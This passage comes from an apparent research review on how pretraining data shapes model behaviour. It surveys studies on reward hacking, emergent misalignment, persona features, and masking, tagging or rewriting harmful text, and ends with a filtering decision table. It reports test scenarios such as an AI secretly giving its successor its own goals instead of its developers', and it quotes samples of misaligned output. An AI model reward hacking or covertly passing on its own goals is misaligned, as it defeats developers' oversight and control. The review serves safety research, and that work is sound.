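Language models wrote the synthetic documents in many forms, including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries. Each document also explains why the AI rejected the other action.

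The test has 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful one. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents cover situations from the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not from the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action, before and after further training on about two million conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

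| Corpus | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Examples of good conduct had by far the largest effect, and that effect lasted through later training. The other differences are harder to interpret. Before later training, the unfiltered model and the one with bad conduct added had rates close to 50% on the article questions, which is what guessing would give. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. Because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, this tendency pulls the model's rate towards 50% and may explain part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered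 models.

After later training, the model trained with added bad conduct chose harmful actions less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable conduct may make it easier to correct afterwards. Timing seems to matter. When they added bad conduct only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the harmful rate on article questions was 73.5% before later training and 47.5% after it, both higher than the unfiltered model's. They trained only one model per corpus, so chance could explain some of these differences.

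These comparisons don't separate approving depictions from disapproving ones. The two sets of synthetic documents differ in what the AI does, while a test of stance would need authors who take different views of the same conduct. The blocklist results are weak evidence that disapproving depictions can still make harmful conduct more likely. Part of the list targeted negative mentions, so many of the stories it removed probably treated the machine as a villain, and the filtered model had a lower rate of harmful conduct. But the blocklist also removed a lot of neutral writing about AI, so it is impossible to tell which documents made the difference.

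Tice and colleagues also tried adding only fiction. One collection consisted of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and another followed a virtuous character through many settings. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents based on the test situations. This may be entirely because those documents resemble the test more closely. Another possible reason is that much of a story's text is plot and scenery. If so, a model may learn less per token from a hateful novel than from a hateful essay.

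### Similar vocabulary, opposite claims

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic continued training pretrained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). One set of documents describes Claude, Anthropic's model, as often doing this, and the other describes Claude as never doing it. Both sets use keywords related to reward hacking about equally often, and neither includes a demonstration of it.

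| Model | Before these documents | After "Claude often does it" | After "Claude never does it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The percentages are the share of answers with reward hacking. The two sets moved the models in opposite directions, but a scorer that measures only topic would probably rate them the same. The more realistic kinds of later training removed most of the harmful effects, although some small ones remained.

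The documents that deny reward hacking also raised the share of answers in which the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward, from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of these documents mention maximising reward, if only to argue that following the user's wishes is the best way to do it. A text can therefore reduce a kind of conduct while making the model reason more often about the ideas behind it. As in *Alignment Pretraining*, however, the two sets of documents differ mainly in what the AI does, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the author's approval.

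### Emergent misalignment and the teaching control

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on replies containing insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues revisited the experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

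Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which users requested the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students in a security class what to avoid. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers think this is because the request gives an innocent reason for the code, so nothing in the examples implies malice.

This control is good evidence that the same harmful text can have different effects depending on its context, but its setup differs from training on a filtered corpus. The context was in the user's request, and the model learned to write the code as its own reply, whereas a security textbook contains both the code and the author's criticism of it.

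Dubiński and colleagues then found that the data could still cause misaligned answers despite its teaching context. They trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on it and asked eight open questions, including one about gender roles. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the prompt also mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, such as "Women belong in the kitchen," compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either prompt, so mentioning a class was not enough to cause them.

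For GPT-4.1, the teaching context seems to have made the bad conduct depend on similar contexts instead of preventing it. If training on documents has the same effect, a model trained on many court records might repeat their slurs mainly when a prompt resembles a court record. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would miss the slurs.

#### Why context might limit the damage

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose in *Inoculation Prompting* that training changes a model's weights less when the model already predicts the text well. An instruction describing the bad conduct before each example makes the example easier to predict, so training on it should change the model's behavior in other contexts less.

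They tested this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples. The trained model showed almost no broad misalignment when tested without the instruction. A similar instruction that mentioned code but not errors did not help, so the instruction had to explain the bad behavior. Some other test prompts, such as "You write insecure code", still triggered the misalignment.

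By this account, words such as "the witness testified" could help if they raise the probability a model gives to the threat that follows. A condemnation 600 words later could not help, because a model predicts each token only from the text before it. These experiments tested neither kind of document.

General statements about the conduct may also be too weak to help. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, then on coding problems that rewarded cheating. The documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. They come close to endorsing reward hacking, but the experiment tested whether they limit the damage from later training, so it doesn't show what endorsement teaches by itself.

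### Warnings do not stop a model from learning the content

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) measured whether a model reproduces the harmful material itself. He fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on different kinds of text about vulnerable code, then asked it to write ordinary programs, such as one that queries a database.

| Fine-tuning text | Outputs with vulnerable code |
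|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% |
| Fiction and news that mention vulnerabilities | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference, and the model trained on them copied them into its answers along with the code. The experiment was small. The percentages are consistent with 30 outputs per row, which would make 83.3% and 76.7% equal to 25 and 23 outputs. The fiction and news figure would then be seven outputs, compared with five for the untrained model, and that difference is too small to show that such text taught the model anything.

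Enkhbayar's result does not contradict the teaching control, because he counted vulnerable code in answers to coding requests, while Betley and colleagues looked for bad conduct on other subjects. Tan and colleagues measured both and found that their instruction prevented broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on. Context can therefore limit how far bad conduct spreads without stopping the model from learning the content.

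That gives a developer who worries about a model's attitudes some reason to treat a warning differently from a recommendation. It also supports judging a document's usable detail separately from its stance.

### Villains on the web

Emergent misalignment may draw on characters that a model learned in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that control emergent misalignment. The most influential feature responded most strongly to pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. Such quotes are often depiction, and the document's author may well disapprove of the character.

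Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open models. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 features linked to misalignment. The results included villains from fan pages, sarcastic opinion pieces, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who described their violence as self-defence. A survivor's account of abuse and a villain's speech take very different positions on harm, so finding both is some reason to doubt that these features track stance. However, a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

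Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on some of these documents. They used a language model to clean up the human-written text while keeping its content and tone, and paired each document with a suitable request. For comparison, they had a language model write new requests and replies based on the same documents.

| Text used to fine-tune Gemma 3 | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
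|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New requests and replies based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New requests and replies based on random documents | 4.0% | Not above 10% |

The human-written text mostly damaged the model's ability to answer coherently. The new requests and replies caused more misalignment. Their subject mattered, since those based on random documents had a smaller effect, but either the question-and-answer format or something about model-written text must also have contributed. The result doesn't show that villain stories are harmless in pretraining, where a model reads far more text and has no established role as an assistant.

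*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the model takes on an evil character. In its experiments, a fine-tuned model gave more evil answers when the test prompt was closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil answers was -0.73. The format of the training data also mattered. This account fits the finding that GPT-4.1 misbehaved when a prompt resembled its teaching data. If it is right, developers have less reason to worry about villains in training data simply because they are villains.

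### First-person reactions and other people's thoughts

In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues published *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, which compared a model's own words with the same words attributed to someone else. They fine-tuned ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but rarely named the belief.

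The training affected much besides the models' reactions. On a questionnaire written by clinicians, the models chose replies that fit the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of questions the training didn't cover. When asked factual questions they had previously answered correctly, models trained on the belief that they are incapable answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

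For three of the models, the researchers also presented the same sentences in other ways. The table shows how many percentage points the choices moved towards the belief.

| Presentation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of another person, "Sam" | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written record of its thoughts | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
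| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam weakened the effect but left at least three-quarters of it, while the worksheet left 51% to 61% of it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect is strongest when the sentences are the model's own replies. They also conclude that grammatical person matters less, because the first-person record had a smaller effect than the report of Sam's thoughts.

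These sentences concern self-worth rather than harm, which limits the comparison with novels and testimony. The models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Nobody in the training text objected to Sam's thoughts. A version in which a therapist explains why Sam is wrong would be closer to counter-speech.

### The same answers in a prompt

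The clearest difference between showing harmful text and presenting it as conduct to copy comes from prompting. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports. They put the answers into a prompt either as demonstrations, with the answers following users' questions as an assistant's replies would, or as documents to consult for background. They then asked 64 other questions, most on different subjects.

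On Gemini 3.1 Pro, demonstrations raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points more than documents did for money advice, and by 31.6 points more for sports advice. The rate with documents stayed below 1%. Money advice in the same question-and-answer layout also had no effect when the pairs were labelled as negative examples or as cases involving other people.

The documents lost their protective effect when the prompt asked Gemini to continue their style and attitude, and misalignment rose from 0% to 68%. The same kind of request had no such effect when the documents contained safe advice. Misalignment therefore required both harmful content and a prompt to treat it as a pattern to follow.

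Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between demonstrations and documents, about 11 points for money advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Grok's answers also depended on the source of the text. When told to continue the pattern, it gave misaligned answers 35% of the time if the money advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time if the advice appeared as output from a software tool. All of these models now have successors, which may respond differently.

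These results can't be carried over to a pretraining corpus. Gemini had learned to distinguish an assistant's replies from reference material before it received the prompt, while a model in pretraining is still learning such distinctions.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train models on two copies of the same corpus, one with only endorsement removed and the other with only depiction removed. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Vetter and colleagues write that even adding or removing their villain documents during pretraining was beyond their budget.

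The two copies would need to lose the same number of tokens. Removing all depictions of ethnic hatred would take out far more text than removing all endorsements, so any difference between the models could come from the amount removed. A third copy that loses the same number of tokens at random would show the effect of removing text regardless of its content. The researchers would also need reliable stance labels, because a scorer that confuses depiction with endorsement would make the copies too similar.

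The experiment would take less compute if it added documents instead of removing them. Researchers could write pairs like the two invented novels about the Orlans, *Ilse's Testimony* and *A Valley of Our Own*, which share a scene but take opposite positions on the expulsion. They could then train one copy of an existing model on the novels that condemn expulsion, another on those that celebrate it, and a third on novels about something else. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU hours to train each model from scratch. At the same rate, an extra billion tokens would take roughly 40 GPU hours, not counting writing the novels or any later training.

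The test should cover the model's attitude towards the Orlans, its conduct on other subjects and its knowledge of the events. Some prompts should resemble the novels, since ordinary questions might not reveal what the model has learned. If only the celebratory novels made the model more hostile, developers would have good evidence for filtering by stance. If both kinds did, a stance filter would still preserve valuable books, but much of the risk would remain.

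## Deciding whether to remove, mask, tag or rewrite

Developers commonly delete documents that a scorer flags, but Reflection AI, for instance, redacts some content instead. The five main options for handling a flagged document differ in how much a model can still learn about the harmful subject.

| Option | What the developer does | What the model can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Trains on the text as it is | The subject, and how to write such text |
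| Remove | Drops the document or the flagged passage | Only what other documents contain on the subject |
| Mask | Leaves the passage in place but doesn't train the model to predict it | How to interpret the passage, from the text that follows it |
| Tag | Adds a marker to the text | The subject, how to write such text, and which text carries the marker |
| Rewrite | Replaces the text with a model-written version that adds context | The facts that the rewriting model kept |

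Removal doesn't have to be permanent. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could later train a filtered model on knowledge that has both good and bad uses, without starting from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

### Removing text above a toxicity threshold

Some of the most detailed figures on removal come from Longpre and colleagues (2023). They scored the documents in a version of C4 with Perspective. For each of several thresholds, they removed the documents that scored above it and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text and, after further training on the relevant tasks, how well it recognised toxic text and answered questions.

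| Documents removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | -9.0% | -0.9% | -0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | -23.8% | -1.6% | -1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | -35.0% | -1.8% | -2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | -52.1% | -5.2% | -2.7% |
| The least toxic 8% | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The last three columns show the change from a model trained on all the text. The strictest filter halved toxic output, while recognition fell by only 5.2% on average. But most of that loss came from the hardest examples. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on a set of hateful posts written to fool classifiers, and from 91.2 to 89.4 on a more ordinary set.

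Filtering with C4's original word list removed 21% of the text and cut toxic output by 25.6%. Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 cut toxic output by nearly as much but removed only 14% of the text.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering may have suffered simply because the filtered models had less text to learn from. They also used Perspective both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output, so the figures cover only the kinds of toxicity that it detects. Perspective often flags rebuttals that quote hateful statements, so the filter probably removed a lot of discussion along with the hatred. Losing either could have made the models worse at recognising toxicity.

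### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after correction, since few people use a model straight from pretraining. They suggest that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to correct.

Models represent many concepts as directions in their internal activity. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

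Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1. A value of 0 means vᵢ is perpendicular to all the other directions, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, a concept with few training examples was highly entangled, and adding examples reduced the entanglement. If toxicity were entangled with informal speech, for example, suppressing one would also suppress the other.

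To test the idea on a real language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for racist and obscene content, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of individual parts of each model. With 25% 4chan text, these classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate than with none, and more of them were highly accurate.

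The next table compares several ways of correcting the models. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
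| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from prompts based on ToxiGen. The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model without it before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary web text, but strong steering made it much worse, raising the loss from 2.62 to 3.23.

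More toxic training text did not always give better results. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that. With preference training, results were about equally good at 10% and 15%, and worse at 20%. Li and colleagues warn that 25% is exaggerated and don't recommend it, and they say the best share has to be found by experiment. Their 10% is about two billion tokens, whereas 10% of Beam's training text would be 2.4 trillion.

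Someone who downloads a model's weights can also switch off the corrective steering, and will then have the more toxic of the two models.

The experiment is weak evidence for keeping endorsement in particular. 4chan posts are a mixture, and in *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), Jiang, Araújo and colleagues found that a sample of 100,000 message pairs from the same collection averaged only 0.19 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues also didn't train a model with court records, histories or counter-speech added, which contain plenty of hateful language and might give a model an equally clear representation of toxicity.

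### Masking text so that a model can read but not write it

Masking is meant to let a model learn from toxic text without learning to produce it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the loss masking that Rathi and Radford later applied to medical tokens. They took OLMo 1B from near the end of its pretraining and trained it on four billion more tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. They scored each sentence with Dolma's classifier and masked those that scored above 0.0001, a very low threshold.

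The masked model recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and its own output was less toxic. Training another model on only the harmless sentences from those documents did not make it better at recognising toxicity. The toxic sentences therefore seem to have been useful as context for the text around them.

The researchers also tried penalising the model for predicting the most toxic sentences, but this made it worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. They note that a penalty is more sensitive to a classifier's false positives than a mask is, which matters if the classifier often flags quotations.

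In a second experiment, a model learned facts about people it rarely named. Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after normal training. It still answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after normal training.

Masking a slur is not enough to deal with endorsement. If a developer masked only the word "mudfeet" on the web page about the Orlans (A), the model would still learn to write "Drive them out of the valley". The mask has to cover the whole endorsing passage. All of page A is endorsement, so masking it would leave nothing to train on and be almost the same as removing the page.

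One solution is to add an unmasked sentence after the page, such as "This page calls for the expulsion of the Orlans." The model would then have to interpret the page to predict the description. This resembles the moral comments that Minder and colleagues wrote into flagged documents, but neither they nor Wang and colleagues report testing the two methods together. The fact-check (B) needs no such addition, because the model can still learn to write the rebuttal that follows the quoted slogan if the developer masks only the slogan.

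### Training on safe text alone

Maini and colleagues compared removal with several other measures on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, each model had ordinary safety training, which brought its attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests with which it complied) close to zero. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems. Even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, so the next table shows how well the refusals survived. Each row from the third onwards adds a measure to the row above it.

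| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text from scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on text with scores 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags | About 8% |

The refusals are dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. The moral education texts are these dialogues rewritten as articles like those on educational websites.

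Training only on text with a score of 0 made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model never saw unsafe text and so didn't learn how to respond to it. The experiment doesn't show that models need to read endorsements of harm, because the filter removed discussion along with endorsement. Under the general-audience rubric, a history of a massacre, a court record and a leaflet about overdoses would all score above 0. Losing the discussion alone could have made the model less safe. The researchers would need to train another model on everything except endorsement to separate the two effects. The difference of five percentage points could also partly be chance if each corpus was used for only one training run.

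In the later rows, the added refusals closely resemble the behaviour the test measures, so some improvement was likely. Because each row adds to the interventions before it, the table also doesn't show what moral education would achieve without the refusals. Still, adding text that explains or refuses harm worked much better in this experiment than removing everything sensitive.

#### Harm tags

For the last row, Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text, at about 5% of positions. The model learns to expect the marker near harmful content. A method called SafeBeam uses this expectation when the model writes:

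1. The model extends several candidate answers by one token.
2. For each candidate, SafeBeam checks how likely the model thinks the marker is to come next.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the most fluent of the rest and repeats the process.

When the researchers introduced the marker only after pretraining, the attack success rate was about 30% instead of 8%. The 8% rate probably depends on SafeBeam as well as the tags, and anyone with the weights can generate text without SafeBeam.

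The tags are also based on the safety score, so a court record and a call for violence could get the same tag, and SafeBeam might then steer the model away from describing a crime at all. A tag could instead record the document's stance. Li and colleagues compared their approach with an older method that puts a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before a text. A developer could similarly write "This page quotes a hateful leaflet to rebut it", although these experiments didn't test such labels.

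### What rewriting does to a historical source

Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages, including one that describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original page gives the place and year, mentions three Black victims, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest is website text, such as an invitation to comment.

The new version is a conversation between a parent and a child who has seen an old postcard of "some people hanging from trees". The parent explains that this was called lynching, that it was often connected to racism, and that some people didn't believe everyone deserves kindness. The part that the paper prints leaves out the place, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs. It also adds the trees, which the original doesn't mention.

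The rewriting also changed the document's stance from neutral to condemning lynching. That may help a model learn that lynching was wrong, but it learns less about what happened. The souvenir trade is especially important because it shows how widely people accepted these murders.

Some of this loss follows from the instructions. The prompts specify podcasts, textbook chapters, children's videos and similar formats, mostly for pupils of about 11 to 14. The model must keep the main ideas and make every sentence safe in isolation. The court record about the Orlans (D) couldn't meet the second rule, because its most important sentence repeats the threat that the accused shouted, and the exact words are the evidence. A safe version might be "The accused said unkind things about the Orlans, which was wrong." A reader couldn't tell from this whether the accused had insulted the Orlans or called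 for their expulsion.

Maini and colleagues tried to reduce such losses by changing their prompt. They first asked for a summary without explicit details, but the summaries often left out critical information. They got better results when they asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud. Benchmark scores suggest that some loss remained. Average performance rose slightly when they added rewritten text to the safe text, from 42.7% to 43.5%, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 34.6% to 33.0%.

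#### Rewriting with fewer changes

Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove toxic content from 4chan messages while keeping any useful information, and tried to change each text as little as possible. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, and the messages remained about as varied as the originals. A small model trained on the new versions correctly answered 92% of questions about facts from the original messages. But Gemini had picked out those facts itself as part of the rewriting task, so the questions didn't cover any facts it overlooked.

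The choice also depends on how much compute is available. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset can take up to a third of the compute needed to train a model on it. A developer who rewrites only flagged text would need much less.

Preserving the meaning is a poor goal when the meaning is the problem. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a model write several new versions of each hateful statement and then chose the one with the highest score:

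Score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

Here t is the toxicity of the new version, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the original is the call to drive out the Orlans, and λ is 0.5. A polite version, "The Orlans should all leave before winter", might have a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.925. A version that condemns the expulsion might have the same toxicity but a similarity of only 0.6, which gives 0.775. The method would choose the polite endorsement, turning open hatred into something like the essay (E), which is harder to detect.

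Shao and colleagues report that training GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on their rewritten text lowered the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 0.42 to 0.18. However, the classifier that measured this toxicity had also helped choose the rewritten versions, and it would probably miss a polite endorsement of harm at both steps.

### When to introduce the new text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when the same rewriting, refusals and tags are introduced. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety measures from the start. Two others began with safe text only and received the measures later, one after 20% of training and the other after 60%. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

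The best timing depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary generation, starting the measures at 20% or 60% produced the safest models straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best in both cases, perhaps because the model had longer to associate the marker with harmful text. Against automatically optimised attacks, however, models using SafeBeam were more robust if the measures had started at 20% or 60%.

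A developer who controls how the model generates text and plans to use SafeBeam therefore has some reason to add the tags from the start. For a model whose weights anyone can download, starting at about 20% looks better. Both conclusions come from small models and may not hold for larger ones.

An earlier start also meant more rewritten text and more refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of such text, which suggests that timing has its own effect.

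Delay may also reduce factual knowledge. TriviaQA accuracy was 12.7% with an immediate start, 10.0% with a start at 20%, and about 6% for the other two models. The rewritten text may have contained facts missing from the safe text. But Maini and colleagues found that adding rewritten text to safe text slightly lowered TriviaQA accuracy, so the evidence on how well rewriting preserves knowledge is inconsistent.

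### A decision table

The table below combines these results with the fields for topic, stance and usable detail. A developer reads it from the top and applies the first row that fits. "Mask and describe" means masking the endorsing passage and adding an unmasked sentence that states what the passage recommends.

| Topic | Author's stance | Usable detail | Decision | Basis for the decision | Invented texts |
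|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving children | Any | Any | Remove | Judgement | None |
| Weapons capable of mass harm | Any | Partial or complete | Remove the steps | Evidence | None |
| Suicide methods and disordered eating | Any | Partial or complete | Remove the steps | Judgement | None |
| Any other case | Endorses, in abusive words | Any | Mask and describe | Evidence for masking, judgement for describing | A, web page |
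| Any other case | Endorses, in polite words | Any | Mask and describe | Judgement | E, essay |
| Any other case | Opposes or neither | Any | Keep unchanged | Judgement | B, fact-check; D, court record |
| Any other case | Unclear | Any | Read more, then keep if still unclear | Judgement | C, novel |

Only two rows rest on direct evidence, and that evidence is limited. The evidence for removing weapon-making steps includes Rathi and Radford's experiments, which tested only medical knowledge. The evidence for masking abusive endorsement comes from a one-billion-parameter model and a classifier that detects toxic wording. That classifier would probably miss the polite essay, so masking the essay relies on a judgement that the method will also work on text it wasn't tested on.

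Deciding to keep discussion unchanged also takes judgement. Removing everything sensitive made models worse at recognising toxicity in one experiment and less likely to refuse harmful requests in another, but both filters removed endorsement and discussion together, so neither experiment shows the effect of removing discussion alone. The case for keeping the court record unchanged is stronger because rewriting it would destroy the testimony. A developer who also wants the benefits of moral education can leave the record as it is and add a separate text explaining why the threat was wrong.

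For the fact-check, masking the quoted slogan is a reasonable alternative to keeping everything. Masking helps prevent the model from learning to write the slogan, but the developer has to locate quotations accurately, because the model loses the most useful part of the page if the mask also covers the rebuttal.

No one can decide about the novel without reading more of it. If the whole book celebrates the expulsion, the developer can mask it and add a description. If the corpus contains only one chapter and the stance remains unclear, the recommendation in the table is to keep it, because one ambiguous chapter probably does little harm. A developer who finds thousands of such chapters from one publisher should look at the source before applying that rule.

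A developer who releases weights publicly can't rely on steering or SafeBeam afterwards, and may prefer to remove abusive endorsement altogether. The developer loses little by removing pages like A, since masking them without a description has almost the same effect. Removing a long document because of one endorsing passage would lose more, so the developer should remove only the passage. Likewise, if a thriller contains a working design for a chemical weapon, the developer can cut the steps and keep the rest of the book.
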